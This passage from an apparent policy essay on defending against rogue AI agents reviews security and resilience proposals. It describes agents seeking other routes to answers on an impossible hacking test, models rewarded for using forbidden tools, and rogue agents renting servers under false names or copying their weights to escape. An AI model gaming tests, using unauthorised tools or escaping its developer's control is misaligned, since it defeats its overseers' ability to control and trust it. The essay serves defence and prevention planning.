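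AI companies have begun to deploy security services in advance, as Drexler urged, but mostly on their own computers. OpenAI uses its own models to attack and repair its research systems, which is a small version of the simulated contests he had in mind. Its monitoring and isolation measures count as mobilized resources.

There is much less outside the companies. The European reserve's annual budget would pay for perhaps 40 or 50 full-time specialists, compared with the 347 in the example, and it covers every kind of computer attack. Drexler's plan also relies on a limit on untrusted actors' capabilities, which no one can yet set, at least for an agent that rents servers under a false name. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, finds deep flaws in both the leading laboratories' security and the regulation of AI, so even owners' control of known systems, which Drexler's plan could most easily take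 for granted, isn't secure.

### The Rideout strategy and its rivals

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan for the United States to get through the transition to AGI without a strategic disaster. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to quickly counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race to AGI or slow it. They borrow from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, when each side protected enough of its forces to survive a first strike.

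Rideout is mainly about rival states, but much of what it proposes would also help against a rogue agent. Spreading out and protecting data centers would make it harder for any attacker to destroy the means to mobilize. An unsigned review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), says the plan includes a new response agency and an intelligence center for AI. It objects that new agencies often add procurement delays and disputes over responsibility, and doubts that the whole program would be as cheap as Rideout suggests. Both objections seem fair. The new agency should have to show in drills that it speeds up decisions.

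*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a commercial case for resilience. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complex and tightly connected. A country that adopts AI later but loses less to accidents could end up ahead of one that adopted it first. This argument may persuade companies that would never pay to prepare for a rogue agent. But a rogue agent, unlike an ordinary accident, could hide and adapt, so defenses that pay for themselves by reducing accidents may not be enough against it.

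Two other proposals concern relations between governments. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which countries would deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage projects they consider dangerous. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Mazarr's approach looks better against a rogue agent, because such an agent has no government to deter, and countries that had prepared to sabotage each other's data centers might mistake an agent's attack for a rival's and retaliate.

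### Prevention or response

Preventing an escape is usually easier than reversing one, because a developer has to secure only its own computers, while a response may have to cover thousands of networks. Prevention also works against an agent that could do great harm without growing. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* notes that the July agents never copied their model's files or looked for other computers to run on, so OpenAI could always have unplugged them. Keeping a model's files inside the company may therefore be the most useful single measure.

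Some prevention takes almost no effort. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, apparently because agents that couldn't solve a task looked for other ways to get the answer. Screening out impossible tasks might have avoided much of the trouble. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded models during training for using tools they weren't supposed to have.

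Other preventive measures are expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave preliminary evidence in August that the company's Astra model might have reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI paused Astra's training for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold, according to a report by the journalist Alex Heath quoted on the blog thezvi. Setting the threshold in advance seems to have contributed to that decision, though so did the July incident and signs that the models were misaligned.

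Defenders need to prepare for a rogue AI as well as try to prevent one, because a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download. Generous and colleagues observe that such models are not far behind the leading ones, and that safeguards built into models are easy to break. But defenders usually get some warning, since a leading company's closed model shows what downloadable ones are likely to do some months later. Those months are a good time to train the ready force against the new abilities, before everybody has them.
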